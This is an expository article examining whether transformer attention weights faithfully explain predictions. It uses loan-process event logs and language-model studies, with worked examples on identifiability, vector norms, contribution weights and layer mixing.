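# Do attention weights show what a transformer has learned? Evidence from language models and business process prediction

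## Attention weights, event logs and what counts as an explanation

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence, a patient's visits or the steps of an office procedure. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it. For each item in a sequence, the network computes attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and determine how much information that item receives from each item in the sequence, including itself. These weights are easy to extract and draw, so people often present them as the reason for a prediction.

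Suppose a bank's software has recorded five events for a loan application: *Submit application*, *Check credit*, *Request documents*, *Receive documents* and *Review file*. A transformer trained on earlier applications predicts that the next event will be *Make offer*, with a probability of 0.80. The attention map, which shows the model's weights, gives *Check credit* the largest weight, 0.60. Can a manager conclude from the map that the model predicts an offer because of the credit check, or that it has learned how the bank's process works?

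### Event logs and next-activity prediction

Business process software records each step as an event. *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a typical definition, in which an event has a case ID, an activity, a resource (the clerk or system that did the work) and a timestamp. The events of one case, in time order, form a trace, and an event log is the collection of all traces. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) treats the log as a multiset, a set that allows duplicates, since two cases can go through the same steps.

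A prefix is the first part of a trace. The five events above are the prefix of a case that is still running, and next-activity prediction means predicting the activity of the sixth event. Finished traces provide training data for this task without extra labelling. A finished trace of eight events can be cut in seven places, and each cut gives a prefix and the activity that followed it. The same prefixes can be used to predict the time until the next event or until the case closes.

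Loan application logs are a standard test bed for business process prediction. *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (2026) lists two among its benchmarks, both from the public Business Process Intelligence Challenges. One of them, the 2012 log usually called BPIC12, is also among the eight logs that Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues used in *Attention Please* (2024) to train transformers to predict the next activity. BPIC12 contains 13,087 cases and 262,200 events but only 24 different activities. A case has 20 events on average and 175 at most, and the cases follow 4,366 distinct sequences.

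The transformer that Käppel and colleagues examined receives only the names of the activities in order, without the loan amount, timestamps or the result of the credit check. It outputs a probability for every activity in the process, and the most probable one is its prediction.

### How a head computes its weights

The network first turns each event into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training and that also encodes the event's position. It then multiplies the embedding by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the information itself. These descriptions are useful memory aids, but the head uses the queries and keys only to compute the weights, and it adds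 up the value vectors.

For event $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every event $j$ (multiply the vectors component by component and add the results). It divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The softmax function then makes all the results positive and scales them to sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

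Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector of event $j$ and $o_i$ the output of the head for event $i$. Vaswani and colleagues write the same computation for all events at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the parameters. The "self" in self-attention means that queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence.

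For the last event of the loan case, *Review file*, the computation might run as follows.

| Event attended to | Scaled dot product | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit application | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Check credit | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.60 |
| Request documents | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.10 |
| Receive documents | 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Review file | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.10 |

The exponential enlarges differences between scores, so scores of 2.5 and 1.1 produce a fourfold difference in weight. The weights must sum to 1, so some events receive weight even when none of them matters to the prediction.

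Papers use the word "score" differently. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, use "attention score" for the number before the softmax and "attention weight" for the number after it, whereas Käppel and colleagues call the number after the softmax a score. Here, "attention weight" always means the number after the softmax.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer, and the transformer for business processes has four heads in a single layer. The network joins the heads' outputs, multiplies them by another learned matrix and passes the result through later layers to produce the prediction.

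Käppel and colleagues print the attention map of a six-event prefix from BPIC12, in which a customer submits an application, the bank handles the lead and pre-accepts the application, and work on completing it begins. The map has a six-by-six grid for each head. Each row shows how one event, as the query, distributes its weight over all six events, so every row sums to 1. Each column shows how much weight one event, as the key, receives from each of the six rows. Columns have no fixed sum, so an event can receive heavy weight from every row or from none.

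With four heads, the five events of the loan case produce 100 weights. The 0.60 on *Check credit* is one of them, taken from the last event's row in one head. Whoever designed the screen chose that head and row. Another head, another row or an average over all of them might have shown the largest weight on a different event, even though the model and prediction were the same.

### Attended to, used, learned

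The map does not record enough to answer the manager's two questions. Saying that the model *attended to* the credit check describes one number, which anyone with access to the network can read. Saying that the model *used* the credit check means that the prediction would have been different with another event in its place, or none. Testing this takes an intervention, which means changing an input, a weight or a component and recording what happens to the prediction. Saying that the model *learned* the role of the credit check is a claim about many cases. It requires that the model has acquired a dependency that holds in the bank's process, and that its predictions respect this dependency in applications it has never processed before.

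A model can attend to an event without using it. Suppose that in the bank's log *Make offer* follows *Review file* almost every time. The last event, *Review file*, is then enough for the model to give *Make offer* a probability of 0.80. The attention weights still have to sum to 1, and 0.60 falls on *Check credit*, but the value vector from that position doesn't affect the prediction. Deleting the credit check from the prefix leaves the probability at 0.80.

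It is harder to detect when a model uses an event without having learned the rule behind it. Suppose the bank makes an offer only after a credit check, which clerks can run at any earlier step. During the months that the log covers, clerks nearly always ran it second, so the model learned only that a credit check *in second place* makes an offer likely. Deleting the credit check lowers the probability of *Make offer* from 0.80 to 0.30, so the prediction does depend on it. But if the bank later reorganises its work and clerks run the check fourth, the model gives *Make offer* a probability of 0.30 even in cases that meet the rule. Testing the model on other applications from the same months would not have exposed the problem, because they share the old order.

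### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that people confuse when they call an explanation good. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation on the loan screen can easily be plausible but false. A loan officer who sees the credit check highlighted may conclude that the model weighed the applicant's creditworthiness, which seems right because lenders care about credit. But a model that receives only activity names never gets the result of the check. At most, the later steps in the prefix can carry a trace of it.

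Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, though by design these are unrelated to how the system reaches its answers.

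They also argue that using a heat map, such as an attention map, as an explanation assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. If an offer requires a credit check and the documents, one number per event cannot show that both are needed. They object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and so fails on some input. They would instead ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. That seems right for a business, which runs one model on one process and doesn't need to know whether attention is faithful in general.

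### How attention came to serve as an explanation

The habit of using attention weights to explain a model's output began in machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded each sentence as a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) let the network compute a new weighted sum over the source positions for each word it produced. They plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights linked "zone" to "Area", then the next two French words to "Economic" and "European", following the reversed word order in French. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such a plot shows which source positions counted as more important for each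 target word.

Translation was a favorable case for this reading, because word alignment has a roughly right answer and a bilingual reader can quickly check the grid. Even so, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of a standard word-alignment program and found that attention may produce alignments that match neither the program's output nor intuition. In the same year, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention could have the "side benefit" of making models more interpretable, and noted that the behavior of many heads seemed related to the grammar and meaning of sentences.

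By 2016, researchers were also interpreting attention weights in tasks that had no alignment to check them against. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) predicted the star ratings of reviews and presented attention as insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. They had some support for this, since the weight on "good" rose with the review's rating and the weight on "bad" fell. This is evidence that the weights respond to context, but they did not test whether removing the words changed the predicted rating.

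The demand for explanations was stronger in medicine. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) predicted heart failure from the records of about 264,000 patients and treated the visit with the largest attention weight as the influential one. But their formula for the contribution of a single diagnosis or drug multiplies the visit's weight by a second set of attention values, the embedding of the diagnosis or drug, and the weights of the output layer. These other factors can be close to zero or negative, so a visit with a large weight may contribute little or may lower the predicted risk of heart failure. The attention weight, which is never negative, cannot show which.

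In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) asked a physician to judge explanations for a network that assigned billing codes to hospital discharge summaries. For 100 predicted codes, the physician saw text snippets chosen by four methods, without knowing which method had chosen which, and marked those that adequately explained the code. The results list 46 of the attention snippets as informative and 22 as highly informative, compared with 48 and 20 for snippets chosen by simple word overlap with the code's official description.

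The word-overlap method does not use the network. Mullenbach and colleagues point out that it had an advantage, because they left out the cases in which it found no overlap. Still, it did about as well as attention, so the physician's ratings must have measured plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. The attention snippets did well on plausibility.

The direct reading of attention weights still appears in reference works. Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight "a direct indication" of an input's importance relative to the others, and the 2026 monograph credits the weights with "some interpretability".

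### Measuring changes in weights and predictions

Testing whether a prediction depends on the attention weights requires measuring how much the prediction changed and how much the weights changed. Käppel and colleagues adopted the two measures used in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) for business processes.

For predictions they took the total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute differences between two predicted distributions:

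$$\text{TVD}(p,p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - p'(a)|$$

Suppose the loan model gives *Make offer*, *Reject* and *Call customer* probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 before a change, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 after it. The absolute differences are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 0.40. The TVD is half that sum, or 0.20.

Identical predictions have a TVD of 0, and predictions with no overlap have a TVD of 1.

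For attention weights they took the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each of two distributions with their average $m$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) = \sum_j \alpha_j \ln(\alpha_j/m_j)$, and takes the mean of the two results:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, m)$$

If an attention head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two events, and then 0.1 and 0.9, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Each Kullback-Leibler (KL) term is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the mean of the two terms, is also about 0.37.

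The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when the two sets of weights share no events.

The important case is a large JSD with a TVD near zero, where the weights have changed almost completely but the prediction has hardly changed. Jain and Wallace give an example using a negative film review, in which the original weights highlight the word "waste". They constructed other weights that highlight "was" instead, left the rest of the network unchanged, and got the same output, 0.01. This example helped start a long dispute over what such substitutions prove.

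## How one attention head turns weights into an output

An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the value vectors $v_j$, and a head needs both to compute its output, $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A token with a large weight adds little to the output if its value vector is close to zero. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same output, which is one way a prediction can stay the same after a change of weights like the one in Jain and Wallace's film review.

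### A large weight on a short vector

Suppose a loan application has had only three events, and the value vectors have two components each (real ones usually have dozens). For the last event, *Review file*, one head computes these numbers:

| Event attended to | Attention weight | Value vector | Its length | Weight × value vector | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check credit | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
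| Receive documents | 0.20 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.80, 0.60) | 1.00 |
| Review file | 0.10 | (3, −4) | 5 | (0.30, −0.40) | 0.50 |

The output is the sum of the three products, (1.17, 0.20). *Check credit* has by far the largest weight but adds the least to the output. Setting its value vector to zero changes the output only slightly, to (1.10, 0.20), whereas doing the same to *Receive documents* changes it to (0.37, −0.40).

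The weight of 0.70 on *Check credit* still affects the output, because the weights must sum to 1 and only 0.30 is left for the other two events. If *Check credit* were missing from the prefix and the other scores stayed the same, the softmax would give *Receive documents* a weight of 0.67 and *Review file* 0.33. The output would then be (3.67, 0.67), more than three times as long. So the credit check adds almost nothing to the sum itself, but it keeps the sum small by reducing the other events' weights. How much an event matters to a head therefore depends on whether one measures its contribution to the sum or the effect of removing it from the prefix.

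### Weight times length

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the attention weight with the length of the weighted vector, as in the table's last column. They measure this length after the network joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a learned matrix, in which each head has its own block, $W^O$. Multiplying the sum by $W^O$ gives the same result as multiplying each value vector before adding, so one can follow each item through this step separately. Their measure is $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\|$, where $\tilde v_j = v_j W^O$ is the projected value vector.

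They applied it to BERT, a language model from 2018 with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input contains separator tokens, which divide one stretch of text from the next. Earlier researchers had found that many heads put very large weights on these separators, and that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. The vector lengths account for this, because the largest weights tended to multiply the shortest vectors. Across the heads, the weight on a separator and the length of its projected value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. A head with nothing useful to collect can apparently put its weight on the separator and pass on very little.

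For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, but in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT also gave rarer words longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75). The attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency, so a map of the weights alone would not show this pattern.

Word alignment in translation provides an independent check on attention weights and vector lengths. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and linked each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with lengths, against 28.4 for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Those figures are for aligning the English word that the network has just taken in.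 For the word it is about to produce, the best layer's error rates were higher, at 47.7 with weights and 41.4 with lengths. Lengths gave lower error rates than weights in both cases, but an analyst still had to know which layer to look at and which English word its weights applied to.

### Adding direction

Length ignores the possibility that vectors cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the output:

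$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output after multiplication by $W^O$, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The right-hand side splits the contribution weight into the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For one head, the contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative or larger than 1. Cunningham and Cirone also define a version that compares each vector with the combined output of all the heads in a layer. In that version, the contributions sum to 1 across all heads and positions, so a head with a small output gets a small share.

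The third column below shows the measure for the loan example, ignoring $W^O$. The last column shows the result when the value vector of *Review file* is (−3, −4) instead of (3, −4). The new vector has the same length and attention weight, but it points largely against the value vector of *Receive documents*.

| Event attended to | Attention weight | Contribution weight | After turning the *Review file* vector |
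|---|---|---|---|
| Check credit | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Receive documents | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Review file | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.69 |

The turn cuts the output to about half its length, from (1.17, 0.20) to (0.57, 0.20). The attention weights and the lengths of the individual vectors stay the same. The contribution weights do change, but a weight of 1.58 is harder to explain to a loan officer than a percentage.

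Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked the words in a text by four measures, namely the attention weight, the weight times the vector's length, the same product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. Then they set the value vectors of the top-ranked words to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. A good ranking should make this damage large. They also removed the bottom-ranked words, where a good ranking should keep the damage small. (Researchers call these two tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency.)

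On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, contribution weights gave the best ranking for every model and removal rate, and attention weights gave the worst. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. The order was much the same on educational web pages, except that DeepSeek-7B departed from it at first when the top-ranked words were removed. The researchers also measured LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice and reading tests. The model kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when they used contribution weights to choose which words to delete.

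This is good evidence that attention weights rank words poorly by what they add to the sum. But the test somewhat favours contribution weights, because it zeroes value vectors, which contribution weights take into account and attention weights leave out. Zeroing a vector also leaves the other attention weights in that layer unchanged, whereas deleting a word from the text would redistribute them, as in the three-event example. The main tests also exempted attention sinks from removal. These tokens draw heavy weight whatever the text is about, and the first token of a text is usually one. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse at once.

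The two measures diverge more when these sinks are included. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights account for 5.5% of the variance in contribution weights over all positions, but 44.9% when the first position is excluded. Multiplying the attention weight by the cosine raises the 44.9% to 83.4%, while multiplying it by the relative length raises it only to 57.9%. Contribution weights are by definition the product of these three factors, so the percentages do not validate the measure. They give an idea of how much a reader misses by looking at attention weights alone, which for these models is mostly information about direction.

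For the first token, Cunningham and Cirone report an average attention weight of 0.708 and an average contribution of 0.142. Their table prints the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, which looks like a copying error, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The token's small contribution still matters, since the model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank its value vector towards zero. They suggest that this vector points slightly against the others (an average cosine of about −0.2) and so cancels the drift that many small attention weights would otherwise add up to. This is only partly compatible with Kobayashi and colleagues' account of the separator. Both describe a token that limits what a head passes on, but in Cunningham and Cirone's 2026 account the token's own short vector helps to limit it.

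### Different weights, same output

Contribution weights are calculated from the attention weights that the head computed. A separate problem is that different attention weights can produce the same output, which complicates any claim that the weights caused it. Suppose three events have value vectors with a single component, with values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) give an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Weights of (0, 1, 0) also give 2, although they put all the weight on the middle event, which the first set excludes. Later parts of the network receive only the output, so they are unaffected by which set of weights produced it.

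Different weights can give the same output even though a softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. For example, (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) also give 2. Any shift in the proportions +1, −2, +1 leaves both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged, as long as no weight becomes negative.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when such shifts exist. They call a head's weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely, given the value vectors. If the $n$ projected value vectors are the rows of a matrix $T$, a row of weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. The shifts $\tilde a$ that leave the output unchanged are those with $\tilde a T = 0$, and they form the left null space of $T$. However long the sequence, $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent rows, where $d_v$ is the number of components in a value vector. The null space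 therefore has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions.

The shifted weights must also still sum to 1, so the shift itself must sum to 0. This adds one more equation, which Brunner and colleagues include by appending a column of ones to $T$, and it leaves at least

$$n - d_v - 1$$

dimensions of harmless shifts. If the sequence is longer than $d_v + 1$, this number is positive. Since every softmax weight is above zero, a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive, and so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, $n = 3$ and $d_v = 1$, which leaves one dimension: the shift +1, −2, +1. The loan example with two-component vectors has $n = 3$ and $d_v = 2$, which leaves none, and its weights are in fact unique. *Check credit* still contributes the least there. A unique weight can be just as misleading about contribution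 as any other.

The theorem establishes only that some changes to the weights have no effect on the output. Others do affect it. For example, with values 1, 2 and 3, changing the weights from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0.6, 0, 0.4) lowers the output from 2 to 1.8.

It also leaves open whether a head could have produced the alternative weights, an objection that Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues raise in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021). A head gets its weights from dot products between queries and keys, and if the keys have $d_k$ components, the table of dot products has at most $d_k$ independent rows. Many sets of weights that satisfy Brunner and colleagues' conditions would need a table with more independent rows than that. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a transformer on film reviews, with 64 components per key. They then sampled reviews between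 66 and 128 tokens long and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. The head could not have produced any of them. But random sampling cannot rule out alternatives that the head could produce, and they themselves conclude that the weights remain prone to being non-unique.

To fix this, they enlarged the value vectors from 64 to 512 components and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them. The null space then stayed empty for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual 64 components, the new design reached 87.7% accuracy on the film reviews, against 80.3% for the standard design. Across ten text classification tasks, it generally did about as well or better. It also has more parameters, which may account for part of the gain. At least on tasks like these, a designer can make the weights unique without losing accuracy.

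### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues also proposed removing the part of each row of existing weights that has no effect on the output. They split the row into a part in the null space of $T$, which they discard, and a part at right angles to it, which they call effective attention.

For the values 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both reduce to effective weights of about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These still give an output of 2, but they add up to 0.86. In this one-component example, they are proportional to the values. In general, effective weights need not sum to 1, and some can be negative. They are the same for every set of attention weights that gives the same output, so they don't show which set the head computed.

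BERT's value vectors have 64 components per head. Brunner and colleagues found that the raw and effective weights were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, as the theory predicts. The correlation between them fell as texts grew longer, up to their sample's limit of 128 tokens. Much of the weight on separators disappeared in the effective weights. In one passage they examined closely, removing this weight revealed a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away that referred to the same people as the verb's object. They warned against concluding much from a single passage.

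In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) followed this up on five language tasks, using a classifier to sort BERT's attention maps by visual pattern. Maps with vertical stripes, which appear when most positions attend to the same token, became less common on all five tasks when effective weights replaced the raw ones. On a question-answering task, their share fell from 27.9% to 5.1%. Weight on the separator fell in four of the five tasks, but weight on the token that opens every BERT input did not. Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths had shown small contributions for both tokens, so the two corrections give different results for the opening token, although both are soundly derived.

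The disagreement is understandable because effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights that has exactly no effect on the output, and it ignores the lengths of the value vectors. A weight can remain after the projection but add little to the output because it multiplies a very short vector. For texts of 64 tokens or fewer, effective attention is normally the same as the original attention, even when the value vectors differ widely in length and direction.

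### The reply of Naim and Asher

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention weights is wrong. They accept that weights faithfully explain a prediction only if different weights would have changed it. This condition fails when different weights give the same prediction, so they look for a version of the weights that satisfies it. They also want these weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, because people can read such weights as a mixture of inputs but can make little sense of negative ones.

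Their proposal, efficient attention, removes only changes to the weights that leave both the output and the sum of the weights the same. For the values 1, 2 and 3, it turns both the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the weights (0, 1, 0) into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which sum to 1 and give an output of 2. Brunner and colleagues had considered such a version but set it aside because they saw no clear way to interpret it.

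Efficient weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove otherwise. Let the values be 1, 2 and 10, and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so that the output is 1.10. Only shifts in the proportions +8, −9, +1 preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. Removing that component gives the efficient weights, about 0.555, 0.488 and −0.043, which still sum to 1 and give an output of 1.10. The error in the proof is in its induction step, which drops one weight and applies the result for $n$ weights to those that remain. That result requires the weights to sum to 1, which the remaining weights generally do not.

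They ran three tests on four text classification datasets, using small networks with one attention layer rather than transformers.

- They replaced the original weights with the efficient ones, and the predictions stayed almost the same, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.02 to 0.03. The algebra guarantees identical outputs, so this checks the software more than the theory.
- They took adversarial weights, which other researchers had constructed to differ from the originals while preserving the prediction, and compared the efficient versions of both. Naim and Asher call the differences negligible. By a weighted distance in their appendix, however, the gap ranges from 0.15 on a set of news articles to 0.70 on a set of sports postings, where the adversarial weights had also failed to preserve the predictions well.
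- They replaced every weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$ and computed efficient weights from the result. The predictions changed, by 0.06 to 0.18 on a measure of distance between distributions. But for a text of 100 words, the new weights sum to 99 instead of 1. No softmax could produce them, so the changed predictions reveal little about what happens when a head distributes its attention differently.

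Brunner and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and Naim and Asher do not really dispute it. One of Naim and Asher's own propositions states that weights are non-identifiable when the sequence is longer than $d_v + 1$. But they reject the inference that non-unique weights can't explain anything, and they have a point, because the output depends on part of the information in the weights, and a projection can isolate that part.

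But picking one representative from each family of equivalent weights is a convention, and any fixed rule for picking would make the weights unique. Naim and Asher stress that a network behaves exactly the same when efficient weights replace the original ones, but this is equally true of effective weights or any other member of the family. They also report that efficient weights tend to be close to uniform. If so, the projection produces unique weights that single out hardly any word, which are of little use to someone who wants to know which words the prediction depended on.

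They also argue more broadly that attention must help to explain the predictions, since transformers do much better than networks without it. The attention layer does matter, but it doesn't follow that the attention weight on a particular word measures how much that word mattered.

### Which prefixes are too long

Business process traces are often shorter than the texts in these studies, so the theorem may not apply to many of them. Käppel and colleagues' transformer has four heads. The number of components in each head's value vectors is usually the embedding size divided by the number of heads, so with four heads and an embedding of 32 numbers, each value vector has 8 components. The output can then determine the weights for prefixes of up to 9 events.

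The table applies the condition to a BPIC12 case of average length (20 events, so 19 prefixes) and to one of maximum length (175 events, so 174 prefixes).

| Embedding size, with four heads | Components per value vector | Longest prefix with unique weights | Prefixes over the limit, 20-event case | Prefixes over the limit, 175-event case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 9 | 10 of 19 | 165 of 174 |
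| 64 | 16 | 17 | 2 of 19 | 157 of 174 |
| 128 | 32 | 33 | none | 141 of 174 |
| 256 | 64 | 65 | none | 109 of 174 |

For a typical loan application, non-uniqueness affects small models but not larger ones. In the longest cases, it affects most prefixes at every model size in the table. Some software sets the size of the value vectors independently of the embedding, so an analyst should read it from the model's configuration rather than calculate it by division. Programs often pad short prefixes with a dummy symbol until all have the same length, and these dummies count towards $n$ unless the head is prevented from attending to them. If a program pads every prefix to 175 positions and lets the head attend to the dummies, none of the models in the table has unique weights for any prefix.

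Even below the limit, different weights can produce nearly the same output, because processes repeat activities. With 24 activities in BPIC12, every prefix of 25 events or more contains at least one activity twice, and many shorter ones do too. In a one-layer model like Käppel and colleagues', the value vectors of two *Call customer* events differ only through their positions. Suppose they are (4.0, 3.0) and (4.1, 3.0), and the head gives them weights of 0.30 and 0.05. Swapping the two weights changes the output by 0.025 in one component. The weights are still unique, but an attention map would highlight the first call over the second even though swapping their weights barely changes what the head passes to the rest of the network.

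## How later layers change what a weight refers to

In the first layer, as in the examples so far, the network computes each value vector from the embedding of a single event. But most transformers have several layers, and the second layer computes its value vectors from the first layer's output, in which each position already combines vectors from several positions. An attention map of the second layer still has the original events' names along its edges, but each weight now applies to a mixture of information from several events.

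### Mixed vectors

Suppose a two-layer model with one head per layer processes a prefix of three events. It uses a causal mask, as many language models do, so each event can attend only to itself and earlier events. The weights are as follows.

| Layer and attending event | Check credit | Receive documents | Review file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, Check credit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, Receive documents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
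| Layer 1, Review file | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, Review file | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 1, the *Receive documents* position put 0.8 of its weight on *Check credit*. So although the last row seems to show that the model predicts the next step mainly from *Receive documents*, the information that *Review file* takes from that position may be largely about the credit check.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly the vector $e_j^l$, at position $j$ after layer $l$, reacts to a small change in each input token $x_i$, and turned the results into shares that sum to 1:

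$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l/\partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l/\partial x_k\|}$$

In 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, a position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% of its representation after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and final layer. That is still much more than an equal share, which would be about 1.7% for each of 58 tokens. The position's own token was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

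The labels on a map of a late layer still carry some information. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input embeddings, and for 93% of them the nearest token in the same text was the right one. A vector can therefore carry enough of its original token to identify it even when most of its content comes from other tokens. Much of that content comes from close neighbours, even in late layers. These shares measure sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from the effect of deleting a token, and the figures are for BERT alone. Still, a late-layer weight on the word "credit" applies to a vector in which that word accounts for only about a tenth of the sensitivity.

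### Routes around attention

Information can also reach the prediction without passing through any attention weight. After the heads compute their outputs, a skip connection adds the layer's input back. If $X$ holds the vectors that enter the attention step, $W$ the attention weights and $V$ the projected value vectors, the result is roughly $X + WV$. The attention weight from *Review file* to itself could therefore be nearly zero, and the result at that position would still include its original vector.

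A feed-forward network with its own skip connection comes next, as outlined in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025). It processes each position separately, so it moves no information between events, but it can amplify, suppress or combine what a position has collected. For example, it could respond only when a vector contains signs of both a credit check and received documents. The attention map would look the same whether the network did this or ignored both signs.

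The last layer produces one vector per position, and a classifier turns these into one prediction. Some models use only the vector at a summary position, such as the last token or a special classification token, so only one row of the final layer's attention map affects the prediction. Others average the vectors at all positions, which is called mean pooling. Every row then affects the prediction, and each event also has a direct path to the prediction through the skip connections.

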